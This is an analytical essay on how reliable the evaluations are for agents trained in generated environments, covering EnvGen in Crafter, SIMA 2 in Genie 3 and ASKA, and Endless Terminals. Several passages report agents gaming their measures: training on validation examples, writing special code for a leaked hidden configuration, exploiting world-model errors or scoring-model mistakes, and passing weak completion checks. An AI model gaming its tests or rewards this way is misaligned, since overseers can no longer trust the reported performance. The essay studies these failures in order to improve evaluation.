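Most of the experiments used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced it to test many abilities at once. Every episode takes place in a new random world of forests, lakes, mountains and caves, and the agent sees only the area around it. It can unlock 22 achievements, from collecting a sapling to mining a diamond. Many depend on earlier ones. For example, to make an iron pickaxe, the agent needs wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace, and it cannot mine iron without a stone pickaxe. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, plus 0.1 for each health point it regains and minus 0.1 for each one it loses.

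An agent that explores by trial and error seldom reaches the later rewards. Zala, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *EnvGen*, bring those rewards closer by training the agent partly in modified worlds. Each cycle has four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the game, its objectives and rules, and a blank template of settings. It fills in the template four times, which defines four environments, and explains what each should teach.
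2. A small agent, with about 4 million parameters, trains in these environments for 120,000 steps in total.
3. The agent trains in the original game for another 120,000 steps. It then plays the original game without learning, with 12 random seeds, while the program records how often it unlocks each achievement.
4. GPT-4 receives the average success rate and standard deviation for each achievement, and uses them to fill in the template for the next cycle.

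After four cycles, the agent trains for another million steps in the original game, for a total of 1.96 million. In the run that Zala and colleagues describe, the first report showed that the agent rarely collected coal, so GPT-4 set up an environment for practising that. The second report showed that the agent was weak at making stone pickaxes, and GPT-4 adjusted the environments again. The run uses only four calls to GPT-4, and the first comes before any testing, so at most three reports can influence the environments.

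### What GPT-4 can change

The template for Crafter contains these settings:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Main terrain | Grassland, mountain, beaches or natural |
| Frequency of coal, iron, diamonds and trees | Very common, common or rare, for each |
| Saplings, wood, stone, coal, iron and diamonds at the start | 0 to 9 of each |
| Wood, stone and iron pickaxes and swords at the start | 0 or 1 of each |

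That makes about 20.7 billion combinations, each with any number of random maps. But in the code released by Zala and colleagues, a generated environment differs from normal Crafter only in its world settings and starting inventory. The rules, graphics and rewards for achievements stay the same.

Under these settings, some proxy goals lead to different behavior than the intended goal. Ores lie in the mountains, so an agent might learn to head for mountains and wander rather than look for coal. In a mountain world with little coal, that agent should collect less than one that searches for coal. Starting items can similarly distinguish an agent that checks its inventory from one that always follows the same opening routine. The second agent would waste time gathering wood it already had, although it might lose little reward in a long episode.

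Other proxies still coincide with the intended goal in all 20.7 billion combinations. Coal always looks the same, so no setting can distinguish an agent that seeks coal from one that seeks squares with coal's colour pattern. CoinRun has the same problem, and a wider choice of terrain does not solve it. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* has language models write executable environment code instead of filling in a template, which could in principle separate more proxies from the goal.

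### Where the gain came from

Zala and colleagues compared several ways of spending the same 1.96 million steps, and averaged EnvGen's results over 30 runs. The scores, with standard deviations, and the average rewards per episode were:

| Training before the last million steps | Score (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original game only | 26.4 ± 2.1 | 12.1 |
| Generated environments, from easy to hard | 26.8 ± 1.5 | 12.7 |
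| Generated environments, adversarial choice | 26.8 ± 0.8 | 12.2 |
| Generated environments, fixed | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 12.6 |
| EnvGen, with feedback | 32.2 ± 0.6 | 12.6 |

EnvGen beat equally long training in the original game by 5.8 points. The fixed environments account for 3.5 of those points, so the feedback added at most 2.3. Some of that gain may not come from the scores, because the agent with feedback also trained in a larger variety of environments. Zala and colleagues did not test a version in which GPT-4 kept writing new environments without seeing scores and the agent trained on them without sorting or selection by difficulty, so the effect of the feedback itself remains uncertain.

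The two curricula that gave GPT-4 no such feedback started from 16 generated environments. A separate validation agent trained on each, and its scores were used to rate the environments' difficulty. The easy-to-hard curriculum worked through them four at a time. The adversarial one began with the four hardest, then repeatedly generated new sets and chose the four on which the current agent did worst. Zala and colleagues modelled this on ACCEL, but selected for low scores rather than high regret. An agent can score low because little is achievable in an environment, as with the walled-off cheese in the corner maze. The adversarial curriculum's 26.8% is therefore weak evidence against regret-based training.

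The choice of language model also mattered. With fixed environments, the agent scored 29.9% when GPT-4 generated them, 26.3% with DeepSeek Coder and 21.5% with GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 score is lower than the score from training in the original game alone, so poor environments can do harm. When the team replaced names such as "coal_rarity" with meaningless labels, EnvGen's score fell from 32.2% to 28.5%. GPT-4 evidently used prior knowledge of such games as well as the agent's results.

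### What the score measures

A Crafter score summarizes 22 success rates. If s_i is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement *i*, the score is

S = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + s_i)] − 1.

This average gives great weight to rare achievements. For an agent with a score of 30%, raising one success rate from 0 to 1% adds about one point to the score, while raising another from 90 to 95% adds less than a tenth of a point. Three achievements going from 0 to 3% would account for nearly all of EnvGen's advantage over longer training in the original game. EnvGen's largest gains were on achievements with many prerequisites, such as making stone and iron tools. These gains are real, but they had much less effect on the average reward, which rose from 12.1 to 12.6.

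Hafner's protocol calculates the rates from training episodes, with no separate test phase. Zala and colleagues used the episodes from the last million training steps. Each episode has a new world, so the agent cannot raise its score by remembering a map. But the agent keeps learning during those steps, and the score combines its early and late attempts, so a high score may reflect fast learning as much as the skill of the finished agent.

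EnvGen scores the agent in the original game, where it has to start from nothing. An agent that had learned only to exploit the worlds GPT-4 tends to create, with their convenient tools and plentiful ores, would do badly there but might still do well in more of GPT-4's environments. Zala and colleagues did not test the agent in fresh environments from GPT-4, so their results do not show how well it generalizes to them.

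The original game isn't a held-out test of the agent's goals either, because the agent spends 1.48 million of its 1.96 million training steps there, about three quarters, including every step that counts towards the score. If a proxy goal works as well as the intended one in normal Crafter, the agent can learn the proxy there and still score well. Training in GPT-4's environments might correct some of these proxies, but the published score would not show it.

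### Heist and its missing split

The appendix reports a smaller experiment with Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent must open three coloured locks to steal a gem. GPT-4 generated environments only once, without feedback. One agent trained for 25 million steps in the original game, and another trained for 5 million in generated environments and then 20 million in the original. The first had a success rate of 25.9% and the second 37.7%, based on 100 test episodes for each of 10 seeds. The gain of 11.8 points is smaller than the first agent's standard deviation of 13.2, so it is less certain than the Crafter result.

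It is unclear how many of the test levels were new to the agent. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* describes two protocols for Procgen. To measure generalization, researchers train on a limited set, normally 500 levels in hard mode or 200 in easy mode, and test on the full distribution. To measure how quickly an agent learns, they train and test on the full distribution. For Heist, Zala and colleagues follow the evaluation in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Moon, Yeom and colleagues, 2023), where agents trained in hard mode. Neither paper states a split between training and test levels.

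If both teams used the full distribution throughout, most test levels would have been new to the agent, because the generator can make so many. The experiment would then be a same-generator test for the original game, like the Crafter score. It supports the claim that generated environments helped the agent learn Heist, but it provides little evidence of generalization beyond Heist's levels.

### When reused scores become misleading

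A test can influence what it measures even if the agent never trains on test items. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of shortcuts that agents take in machine-learning tasks, distinguishes three routes: related samples in both the training and test sets, near-duplicates, and repeated queries to the evaluator. EnvGen queries the evaluator repeatedly by design. GPT-4 never sees a test world, but the agent's results there shape the agent's later training.

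The statistical problem with this kind of reuse is that a score is trustworthy only if the thing being scored does not depend on the test sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout*, a 2015 article in *Science*, demonstrated the danger with random data. They created records with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so that no classifier could truly be more than 50% accurate. A simulated analyst then did the following:

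1. Split the data into a training half and a holdout half of 10,000 records each.
2. Pick the 500 attributes that correlate most strongly with the label in the training half.
3. Keep those whose correlations have the same sign and are large enough in the holdout half too.
4. Combine them into a classifier and measure its accuracy on the same holdout half.

The reported accuracy was over 63%. In step 3, the analyst kept the attributes that happened to match the holdout labels, and in step 4 those coincidences counted as successes. Scoring the classifier on fresh data would have avoided the error.

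A companion paper by the same group, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), relates the risk to the amount of feedback. If the feedback consists of *k* bits, it can take at most 2^*k* different forms, and so can lead to at most 2^*k* different results, if all other random choices stay fixed. For a single agent chosen in advance and scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the average over *n* levels is wrong by more than *t* is at most 2e^(−2*nt*²). Allowing for every agent the feedback could have produced multiplies this by 2^*k*. To keep the chance below δ, it is enough to have

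*n* ≥ [*k* ln 2 + ln(2/δ)] / (2*t*²).

Without feedback, estimating a score to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 738 levels. If EnvGen gives GPT-4 three reports, each with 22 success rates and 22 standard deviations rounded to whole percentages, the feedback contains at most about 814 bits. By a rough calculation, the same guarantee would then require about 114,000 levels in the worst case. This assumes that the final score comes from the levels that produced the feedback.

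EnvGen avoids that problem because its final score comes from the last million training steps, in worlds generated after GPT-4 had used the feedback. If GPT-4's environments had suited the agent specifically to the feedback worlds, the advantage would not have carried over to the new ones. This protection is easy to add with a generator, since a new test set needs only new random seeds.

When fresh levels take a lot of work because people have to build them or judge the results, analysts can reuse a holdout set with Thresholdout, an algorithm from Dwork and colleagues. It compares the training score with the holdout score. If the two differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, the analyst receives the holdout score with random noise added. Otherwise, the analyst receives only the training score. This lets the analyst make a very large number of queries before the holdout set stops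 being reliable, provided that not too many of them expose overfitting.

The choice of EnvGen's settings is a more plausible source of bias. Zala and colleagues compared different numbers of cycles and environments and different mixtures of training steps, and their default scored highest in each comparison. For instance, the default of four cycles scored 32.2%, while forty cycles scored 30.8%. If they chose the defaults by these scores, the reported result is the best of several noisy measurements and is probably a little too high. The effect should be small with 30 runs per setting, although those runs started from only three sets of environments written by GPT-4.

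### Why image benchmarks held up

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains that when an analyst reuses a test of *n* items and chooses *k* queries in response to earlier answers, the worst-case error grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). If the queries are chosen in advance, it grows only with √((log *k*)/*n*). After about as many adaptive queries as test items, the usual guarantee no longer places a useful limit on the error.

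Reusing test sets has done less harm in practice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. They followed the original collection and labelling procedures, then divided the difference between old and new scores into three parts. The adaptivity gap comes from fitting the old test set, the distribution gap comes from differences between the old and new sources, and the rest comes from chance in the new sample.

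Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new version of CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet. But the ranking of models hardly changed, and the newer, better models lost less accuracy than the older ones. If a decade of reusing the old tests had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most opportunity to adapt to those tests. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, even though the team tried to match the originals.

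Other evidence supports this. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), about 60% of the tuning runs showed no overfitting to the validation scores that guided them. The paper also cites an earlier study of Kaggle competitions that found little harm from repeated use of public test sets. One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models make similar predictions, so testing many of them is less like testing many independent guesses.

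This makes the distribution gap the bigger concern for EnvGen. Fresh Crafter worlds remove the adaptivity gap, but they share their rules, graphics and usual arrangement of objects with the training worlds. If a model could score more than ten points lower on careful attempts to copy an image benchmark, a high score in Crafter is weak evidence that an agent would do well in a game that differs in those respects.

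### Passing on scores or passing on levels

A score showing that the agent collects coal in 2% of episodes points to a weakness but doesn't include the coal's location. If the generator received the test maps, it could reproduce them, and the agent could then train on the same maps used to test it. Regret-based methods deliberately reuse the levels they store in this way.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied both kinds of access with AI agents that developed machine-learning models. On eight datasets, agents that saw only validation scores for up to several hundred attempts showed no noticeable overfitting. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did just as well. In another experiment, the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints,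 that score was more than 10% better than the score on data the agents had never seen, often because they had trained on the validation examples. This experiment changed both the access and the instructions, and some tasks had smaller or noisier validation sets, so it does not isolate the effect of letting agents read the examples.

A written description can also reveal what is on a test. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had language models repeatedly improve programs and found that 30% of the improvements failed to carry over to a configuration kept out of the search. Some task descriptions had accidentally named that configuration, and models wrote special code for it until Gallego removed the name. EnvGen's prompt likewise lists all 22 achievements that make up the test.

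Giving GPT-4 only scores protects the test worlds but makes proxy goals harder to correct. If an agent collects coal in 60% of episodes by wandering through mountains, the score doesn't show why it succeeded. The scores also cover only the original game. If the agent fails in a generated environment whose mountains contain little coal, it may learn something from the failure, but GPT-4 never receives that result and so can't use it to create more such environments.

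### A cleaner design

The following design is the author's own proposal, not a method from the EnvGen paper. It keeps the feedback but adds a second set of levels whose results GPT-4 never receives:

1. Before training, reserve two separate blocks of random seeds for the original game, one for feedback and one for the exam. Train on neither.
2. After each cycle, let the agent play the feedback worlds without learning, and send GPT-4 only the 22 success rates and their spreads.
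3. Use the feedback worlds for every other decision as well, such as the number of cycles or the choice of language model.
4. When all training and all decisions are finished, let the final agent play the exam worlds once. Publish each success rate along with the overall score, and use new exam worlds for the next version of the system.

Bertran and colleagues already separate their data in this way. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a related procedure for choosing prompts and other settings of language models. Researchers finish the search and freeze a shortlist before estimating performance on fresh data. For EnvGen, running the final agent on both sets would also measure the adaptivity gap directly. The exam needs many episodes because the score depends heavily on rare achievements. If the true success rate is 3%, the estimate has a margin of error of about one percentage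 point with 1,000 episodes and about a third of a point with 10,000.

One could train a second agent the same way but give GPT-4 a different agent's success rates. If the second agent did as well as the first, the new environments would be helping for reasons other than their fit to the agent's weaknesses.

None of this would separate the proxies that occur together in normal Crafter. The exam also needs worlds where they don't, for example by changing how coal looks or placing it outside the mountains, and results from these worlds should be reported separately from the ordinary score. Neither the training worlds nor GPT-4's prompt should reveal the changes. Gallego recommends that hidden tests vary something a model cannot list in advance, which rules out choosing another value from GPT-4's template. The designers would still have to decide which proxies to separate, and they could easily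 overlook the one the agent had relied on.

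## SIMA 2 in Genie 3: training and test scenes from one world model

In EnvGen, a language model fills in the settings of an existing game, and the game's code determines what each action does. A world model needs no game code. It predicts what the agent will see after each action, and it usually learns from video how scenes change. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, December 2025) describes an agent that trained in some scenes generated by the world model Genie 3 and was tested in others.

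### A generator without readable rules

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced the model, which generates a world from a text prompt. A person or an agent can move through that world at 24 frames per second. Each frame depends on the prompt, the earlier frames and the latest action. The model does not rely on an explicit 3D map, so a tree stays in place only because the network generates it there again. Its visual memory reaches back about a minute. Small inaccuracies tend to build up, although the worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes.

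Anyone can read CoinRun's program and see that the coin is always at the right-hand end. Genie 3 has no readable rules describing the worlds it can generate, so researchers can look for regularities by sampling worlds but can't check the rules for any they missed.

Genie 3 also provides no reward. It simulates the results of the agent's actions without receiving the agent's goal, and it outputs video rather than a list of objects and positions that a program could check. A person or another model therefore has to judge from the video whether the agent succeeded.

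### Training on scored attempts

SIMA 2 is a small Gemini model, from Google's family of language models, that the team trained mostly on recordings of people playing video games. It sees the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. To let it improve in an unfamiliar world without more human demonstrations, the team used two further Gemini models in a cycle:

1. A task setter looks at the current scene and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out.
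2. The agent attempts the task, and the system records a video.
3. A scoring model rates the video from 0 to 100. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The agent trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle starts again.

The team adjusted the rubric until the scores matched human preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. This check is sensible, but it only covers the kinds of attempts in that dataset. An agent that has since trained for high scores may produce videos that the scoring model scores incorrectly in new ways.

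### From town to countryside

For the Genie 3 experiment, the SIMA Team used urban scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks involved finding and reaching something, such as a lollipop in a candy store in training or a red mushroom in testing. After training, the agent's scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also outscored the original agent on most of the test tasks.

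These gains are harder to interpret than a change in success rate. A 25-point gain could raise an attempt's score from 30 to 55, turning a failure into a success, or from 60 to 85, which might only mean that the agent took a more direct route.

The natural scenes used in the test had different scenery and objects from the training scenes, not just a different random seed. But this was still a same-generator test, because Genie 3 produced both sets of scenes. Training and testing also used the same scoring model and mostly the same kind of task.

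It could still expose some proxy goals. Suppose the agent had learned to follow the pavement until it reached something that looked like the target. It might score highly in town, but this habit would help little in a forest. The gains on most test tasks are therefore evidence that at least some of what the agent learned did not depend on streets.

Other proxies could work in both settings. An agent that walks towards the most brightly coloured object might reach both the lollipop and the mushroom. Detecting this would require a scene with a dull target and a bright distraction. Genie 3 may also compose scenes in regular ways. If it tends to place the objects named in a prompt straight ahead of the starting point, walking forwards will often succeed in both towns and forests, much as going right succeeded in CoinRun.

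### Higher scores without more successes

The split between training and test scenes could not expose an agent that had learned to exploit the scoring model's errors, because the same model scored both. Suppose the agent stops a few steps short of the mushroom, with the mushroom filling the middle of the screen, and the scoring model counts this as arrival in training. The test would then count it as a success too.

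Let *p* be the share of attempts that really succeed, *m* the share of successes that the scoring model rejects, and *f* the share of failures that it accepts. The recorded success rate is then

*q* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

In a hypothetical example, if the real success rate *p* is 40% and both error rates are 10%, the recorded rate is 42%. If training leaves *p* unchanged but makes the agent's failures look more like successes, so that *f*, the share of failures scored as successes, rises to 40%, the recorded rate rises to 60%. The same happens in natural scenes if the scoring model is as easy to mislead there. But the recorded rate would also be 60% if real success had risen to 62.5% and the error rates had stayed at 10%, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

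An extreme version of this happened in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), where a robotics agent trained on rewards from a vision-language model that judged from images whether the agent had completed its task. On a task called Assemble-Nut, the predicted reward rose during training although the agent never completed the task. That model used a generic prompt, and the SIMA Team's calibrated rubric may well be less prone to such errors. But the team reports no independent check of its Genie 3 scores.

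For some of its tests in commercial games, the SIMA Team already asks five people to rate each video. If people rated the Genie 3 videos from before and after training in the same way, without knowing which were which, the team could estimate *f* at both points and see whether it had risen.

### Two experiments in ASKA

The SIMA Team ran the same training cycle in ASKA, a commercial survival game about building a Viking village. SIMA 2 had not trained on it before. The team did two experiments there, and one gives stronger evidence than the other.

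In the first, the agent practised a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. The original SIMA 2 scored above 50 on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, the agent scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least several hours.

The tasks and the scoring model were the same in training and evaluation, so this result shows that the cycle can raise the scores it trains on. Real learning probably explains much of the rise, since the team describes the agent finding its way to objects it had not known before. The comparison with people is weaker evidence because the agent had trained for many attempts on this rubric, which penalizes unnecessary actions, while the people had only learned to play the game.

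In the second experiment, the task setter chose tasks that would help the agent progress through the game. It also received the agent's scores, as GPT-4 did in EnvGen, and used them to focus on weak skills such as crafting. Errors in the scoring model can therefore also distort the curriculum, because a task scored too high looks mastered and may get less practice.

In the final test, people gave the agent instructions and watched how far it got through the game's technology tree, the sequence of things a player must make to unlock others. The trained agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and ended by building a shelter within the one-hour limit.

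This is stronger evidence because the game determines whether the shelter exists. An agent that only appears to pick up sticks has none to build with, so it can't complete later steps that need them, even if Gemini gives it a high score. Another company designed the technology tree, independently of the task setter and the scoring model.

The test also has limits. The agent had trained in the same game, on skills chosen for this kind of progress. The instructors could adapt to what it did, and the team describes how far each agent got instead of giving a success rate over many attempts. A person chose each next step, so the test is weak evidence of what the agent would pursue if left alone for an hour.

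The SIMA Team also has automatic tests for ASKA, in which a program checks the text on the screen. The team used these tests to compare the original SIMA 2 with an earlier agent, but reports no results from them for the agent that had trained on its own attempts. Those results would have given a repeatable measure that did not depend on Gemini's judgement.

### When the world model is wrong

Even a perfect scoring model would not solve the problem of training and testing in the same world model, because the events in the video may be impossible. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot policy trained in a world model to pick up a box. The policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, which made the box jump into its grasp. A test in the same world model could show the box jumping again, and a scoring model that judged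 the video accurately would record a success.

The researchers ran the faulty policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, and used the recordings to correct the world model. That real-world test became training data for the world model, so measuring the next policy fairly would require new trials on the robot.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the general problem. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in the real environment and J_M(π) its expected return in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

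J_M(π₁) > J_M(π₂) but J(π₁) < J(π₂).

The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, but it does not show how often training will favour the worse policy. It also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead one can use the model while avoiding a relaxed form of exploitation.

Such reversals occur in practice. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three robot policies on 17 tasks in five world models. When the models used only two sampling steps to generate their output, the policy Octo scored higher than the policy OpenVLA in some of them, although OpenVLA does better on real robots.

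### Comparing scores inside and outside the model

Robotics researchers can measure this problem directly by running the same policy in the world model and on a robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes the correlation between the two success rates, across policies or tasks, as a key measure of a world model's value for testing. *RoboWorld* (2026), *ProWorld* (2026) and *PlayWorld* (2026) report this correlation against real robots, and *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports it against a conventional physics simulator. ProWorld's comparison also included two other world models, Cosmos 3 Nano and Ctrl-World.

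| World model | Outside measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeSim | Success rates in the LIBERO physics simulator | 0.99 |
| RoboWorld | Real-robot leaderboard, eight policies | 0.989 |
| ProWorld | Real success rates, 12 policy–task pairs | 0.95 |
| PlayWorld | Real success rates, 20 trials per policy | 0.88 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | Same as ProWorld | 0.67 |
| Ctrl-World | Same as ProWorld | 0.33 |

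The best of these figures are high enough for a world model to be useful in choosing among policies, but they depend heavily on the model. Scores inside Ctrl-World tracked reality poorly in this comparison, and nobody could have known that from those scores alone.

A world model's success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If the model added 20 percentage points to every policy's real rate, the correlation would still be 1. *ProWorld* fits a line to its results, and on that line a policy that succeeds 10% of the time in reality scores about 19% in the model. The line gave 26% before the researchers added recordings of failures to the model's training. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that tasks were easier in both of the world models it tested than in reality.

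*DreamTrue* (2026) had people, not a model, judge the generated videos, and compared their judgements with the outcomes in a physics simulator. An ordinary world model tended to show the robot completing tasks even when it had failed to grasp the object. The average error in success rates was 12.9 percentage points, and a different training method reduced it to 7.1. Using human raters would therefore help when a scoring model misjudges the video, but not when the video itself shows a false success.

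Whether the invented success counts as an error depends on what SIMA 2's score in Genie 3 is meant to predict. If the only aim is to reach mushrooms in Genie 3, it isn't an error, because the generated forest has no real counterpart to check it against. It becomes one when someone uses the score to predict behaviour in another game or on a robot.

### After training inside the model

These correlations may not hold for agents that trained inside the model that tests them. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), scores in the simulator correlated strongly with real performance on four tasks, though they were slightly higher than the real scores. But the policies had learned from real-world data, so they had no chance to adapt to the simulator's errors. The tests also began from positions in the simulator's training distribution, where its predictions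 should be most accurate.

Training inside the model changes which situations the agent gets into. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. *WoVR* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning on false successes rewards the agent for exploiting the model's errors. So a policy that has spent thousands of episodes in the model could get a badly inflated score there, even if the correlation is 0.99 among policies trained elsewhere.

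The way to find out is to train agents inside a world model and test them outside it. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trained policies using seven world models, two simulated robot tasks and three kinds of reward, including one from a vision-language model, then tested every policy in a conventional simulator using that simulator's own success criterion. Every combination of world model and reward improved on the starting policy, but training directly in the simulator worked better. The published scores are the best that each policy reached during training, so they are probably a little too high.

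*WorldArena 2.0* also tested two of the policies on a real robot that had to lift a bottle. The starting policy made 10% of the possible progress through the task's stages, compared with 25% for a policy trained in WoVR's world model and 30% for one trained in Ctrl-World. Ctrl-World had the lowest correlation in the table above, so a model that predicts success rates poorly in one setting may still provide useful training in another. The tasks and robots differed, and two policies are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

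Developers increasingly use one world model for both training and testing. Davies and colleagues present PrimeSim as a simulator for training and testing robot policies. Sci-Tech Today's *Waymo Taps DeepMind’s Genie 3 to Build ‘Waymo World Model’* (2026) reports that Waymo, the self-driving car company, has adapted Genie 3 to train its driving system on rare events such as floods and to test how the system responds. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously on real roads, so the company can compare simulations of common situations with real driving data. It will have few real cases to compare with simulations of a tornado or a plane landing on a motorway.

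In October 2026, Google DeepMind released Genie 4, a successor to Genie 3. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes it as a real-time world simulation steered by Gemini models. According to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026), Gemini monitors the scene between the user's inputs and steers it to keep events coherent. If a team repeated the SIMA 2 experiment in Genie 4 with a Gemini scoring model, Gemini would influence both what happens in the video and how it is scored. The team would also need to keep the agent's task out of the prompts that steer the scene, because Gemini might otherwise bring the mushroom to the agent.

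## Endless Terminals: a pipeline's own test set against outside benchmarks

The SIMA Team scored the results of its Genie 3 training only in Genie 3, so nobody can say how much of the gain would carry over to environments from another source. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Endless Terminals* for agents that work in a computer terminal, a text window for typing commands. They built a pipeline that generates terminal tasks automatically, trained three small language models on its tasks, and tested them on new tasks from the same pipeline and on two sets of tasks from elsewhere. The gains were much larger on the pipeline's own tasks. The agents may have learned what this pipeline tends to produce, but the outside tasks were also harder and of different kinds.

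### How the pipeline makes a task

The pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model writes a task. Its prompt combines a random category, such as log analysis or database queries, with a random complexity level and scenario. The model returns an instruction for the agent and a private section with the exact file contents, paths and expected results.
2. The model defines a container, which is an isolated computer system with the files the task needs, and writes tests to check that everything is in place. If the tests fail, it sees the errors and tries again. After three failed rounds the pipeline discards the task.
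3. The model writes completion tests based on the private section. These check the final state of the system, for example whether a file exists and has the right contents. The pipeline confirms that they fail before anyone has worked on the task.
4. OpenAI's model o3 attempts the task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt passes.

The last step removed about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks. The agents then trained on these by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 if the completion tests passed and 0 otherwise.

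Each step gives the training and test tasks something in common. The instructions are precise because a program has to check the result. Gandhi and colleagues say their tasks resemble competitive programming problems more than the vague requests people make of AI assistants. An agent therefore gets little practice at working out what a user meant, and the pipeline's own test would not expose that weakness. The container checks make sure that the necessary files exist, so the agent probably also gets little practice at noticing that something is missing.

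The third step rules out completion tests that pass from the start, but not tests that poor work can pass. If the task is to summarize the errors in a log, and the test checks only that the summary file isn't empty, an agent could pass by writing a single word, both in training and on the pipeline's own test set. The filter wouldn't remove this task either, since o3 would also pass.

Weak checks are common in at least one similar collection. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined TMax, another set of synthetic terminal environments, and found at least one quality problem in more than 60% of them, including weak success checks and checks that did not match the task. The review was automatic and did not run the environments, so it can miss real problems and flag false ones. Still, training on fewer than 30% of the environments produced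 larger gains on two outside terminal benchmarks than training on the full set. The team had also added a penalty for repetitive behaviour, so better checks may not explain all of the improvement.

The o3 filter removes impossible tasks, but it also removes solvable tasks that are too hard for o3. Both the training tasks and the pipeline's own test set therefore lack these harder tasks, which might be useful. Of the tasks that remained, o3 had solved about half in every one of 16 attempts.

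### Scores on three sets of tasks

The development set consists of tasks from the pipeline that the agents had not trained on. The OpenThinker set comes from another project that trains terminal agents. TerminalBench 2.0 is a benchmark of 89 tasks that people selected and checked. The percentages of tasks solved before and after training were:

| Model | Pipeline's development set | OpenThinker set | TerminalBench 2.0 |
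|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 → 18.2 | 0.0 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 → 53.3 | 3.9 → 8.5 | 2.2 → 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned for terminals | 42.6 → 59.0 | 9.7 → 10.2 | 1.1 → 6.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B gained 42.6 percentage points on the pipeline's tasks, far more than the other two models, but only 1.2 points on TerminalBench 2.0, less than either of them. It may have mostly learned skills specific to the pipeline's tasks, while Qwen3-8B may have learned to use a terminal.

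The numbers are too small to support that. One TerminalBench task is worth 1.1 points, so Qwen2.5-7B gained about one task per run and Llama-3.2-3B about two. For a model that solves about 3% of the 89 tasks, the score from a single run has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Gandhi and colleagues averaged the trained models' scores over five runs, which reduces random variation between runs, but a different set of 89 tasks could still have changed the order. On the OpenThinker set, Qwen2.5-7B had the largest gain of the three.

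The gains carried over to some extent, since every model improved on both outside sets. The pipeline produced its tasks before TerminalBench 2.0 was released, so they could not be copies of that benchmark's tasks.

### Harder tasks and different tasks

The outside tasks include subjects that the pipeline may have covered poorly. In five attempts at each TerminalBench task, the trained Qwen3-8B solved 6 of the 26 software-engineering tasks at least once, but none of the 11 tasks in mathematics, machine learning and model training. Of the 77 tasks it never solved, it got stuck repeating the same commands in 39% and ran out of turns in 26%, with some overlap. In many others it stopped early with a wrong answer, often in a specialized field such as cryptanalysis. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on the OpenThinker set to its inclusion of general software-engineering work, such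 as resolving reported issues.

A gain can also shrink just because the test tasks are harder. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on synthetic environments and tested it on BFCLv3, an outside benchmark of tool use. They grouped the benchmark's tasks by the number of tool calls required and found that the model gained 26.7 points on the simple tasks, 15.3 on the medium ones and 1.1 on the hard ones. The agent, its training and the benchmark were the same in all three groups, but anyone who saw only the hard tasks would have concluded that almost nothing carried over from training.

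A rough calculation, which Gandhi and colleagues do not make, shows how far difficulty might explain their results. On the pipeline's tasks, training multiplied Qwen2.5-7B's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 9.5. The same factor would have raised its TerminalBench score from 2.2% to about 18%, but the score rose only to 3.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the same method predicts 2.1%, but the model scored 6.7%. The method therefore predicts far too large a gain for Qwen2.5-7B and too small a gain for Qwen3-8B. However, it assumes that all tasks in a set are equally hard. If most TerminalBench tasks were too hard for Qwen2.5-7B to solve even after training, its expected gain would be much smaller.

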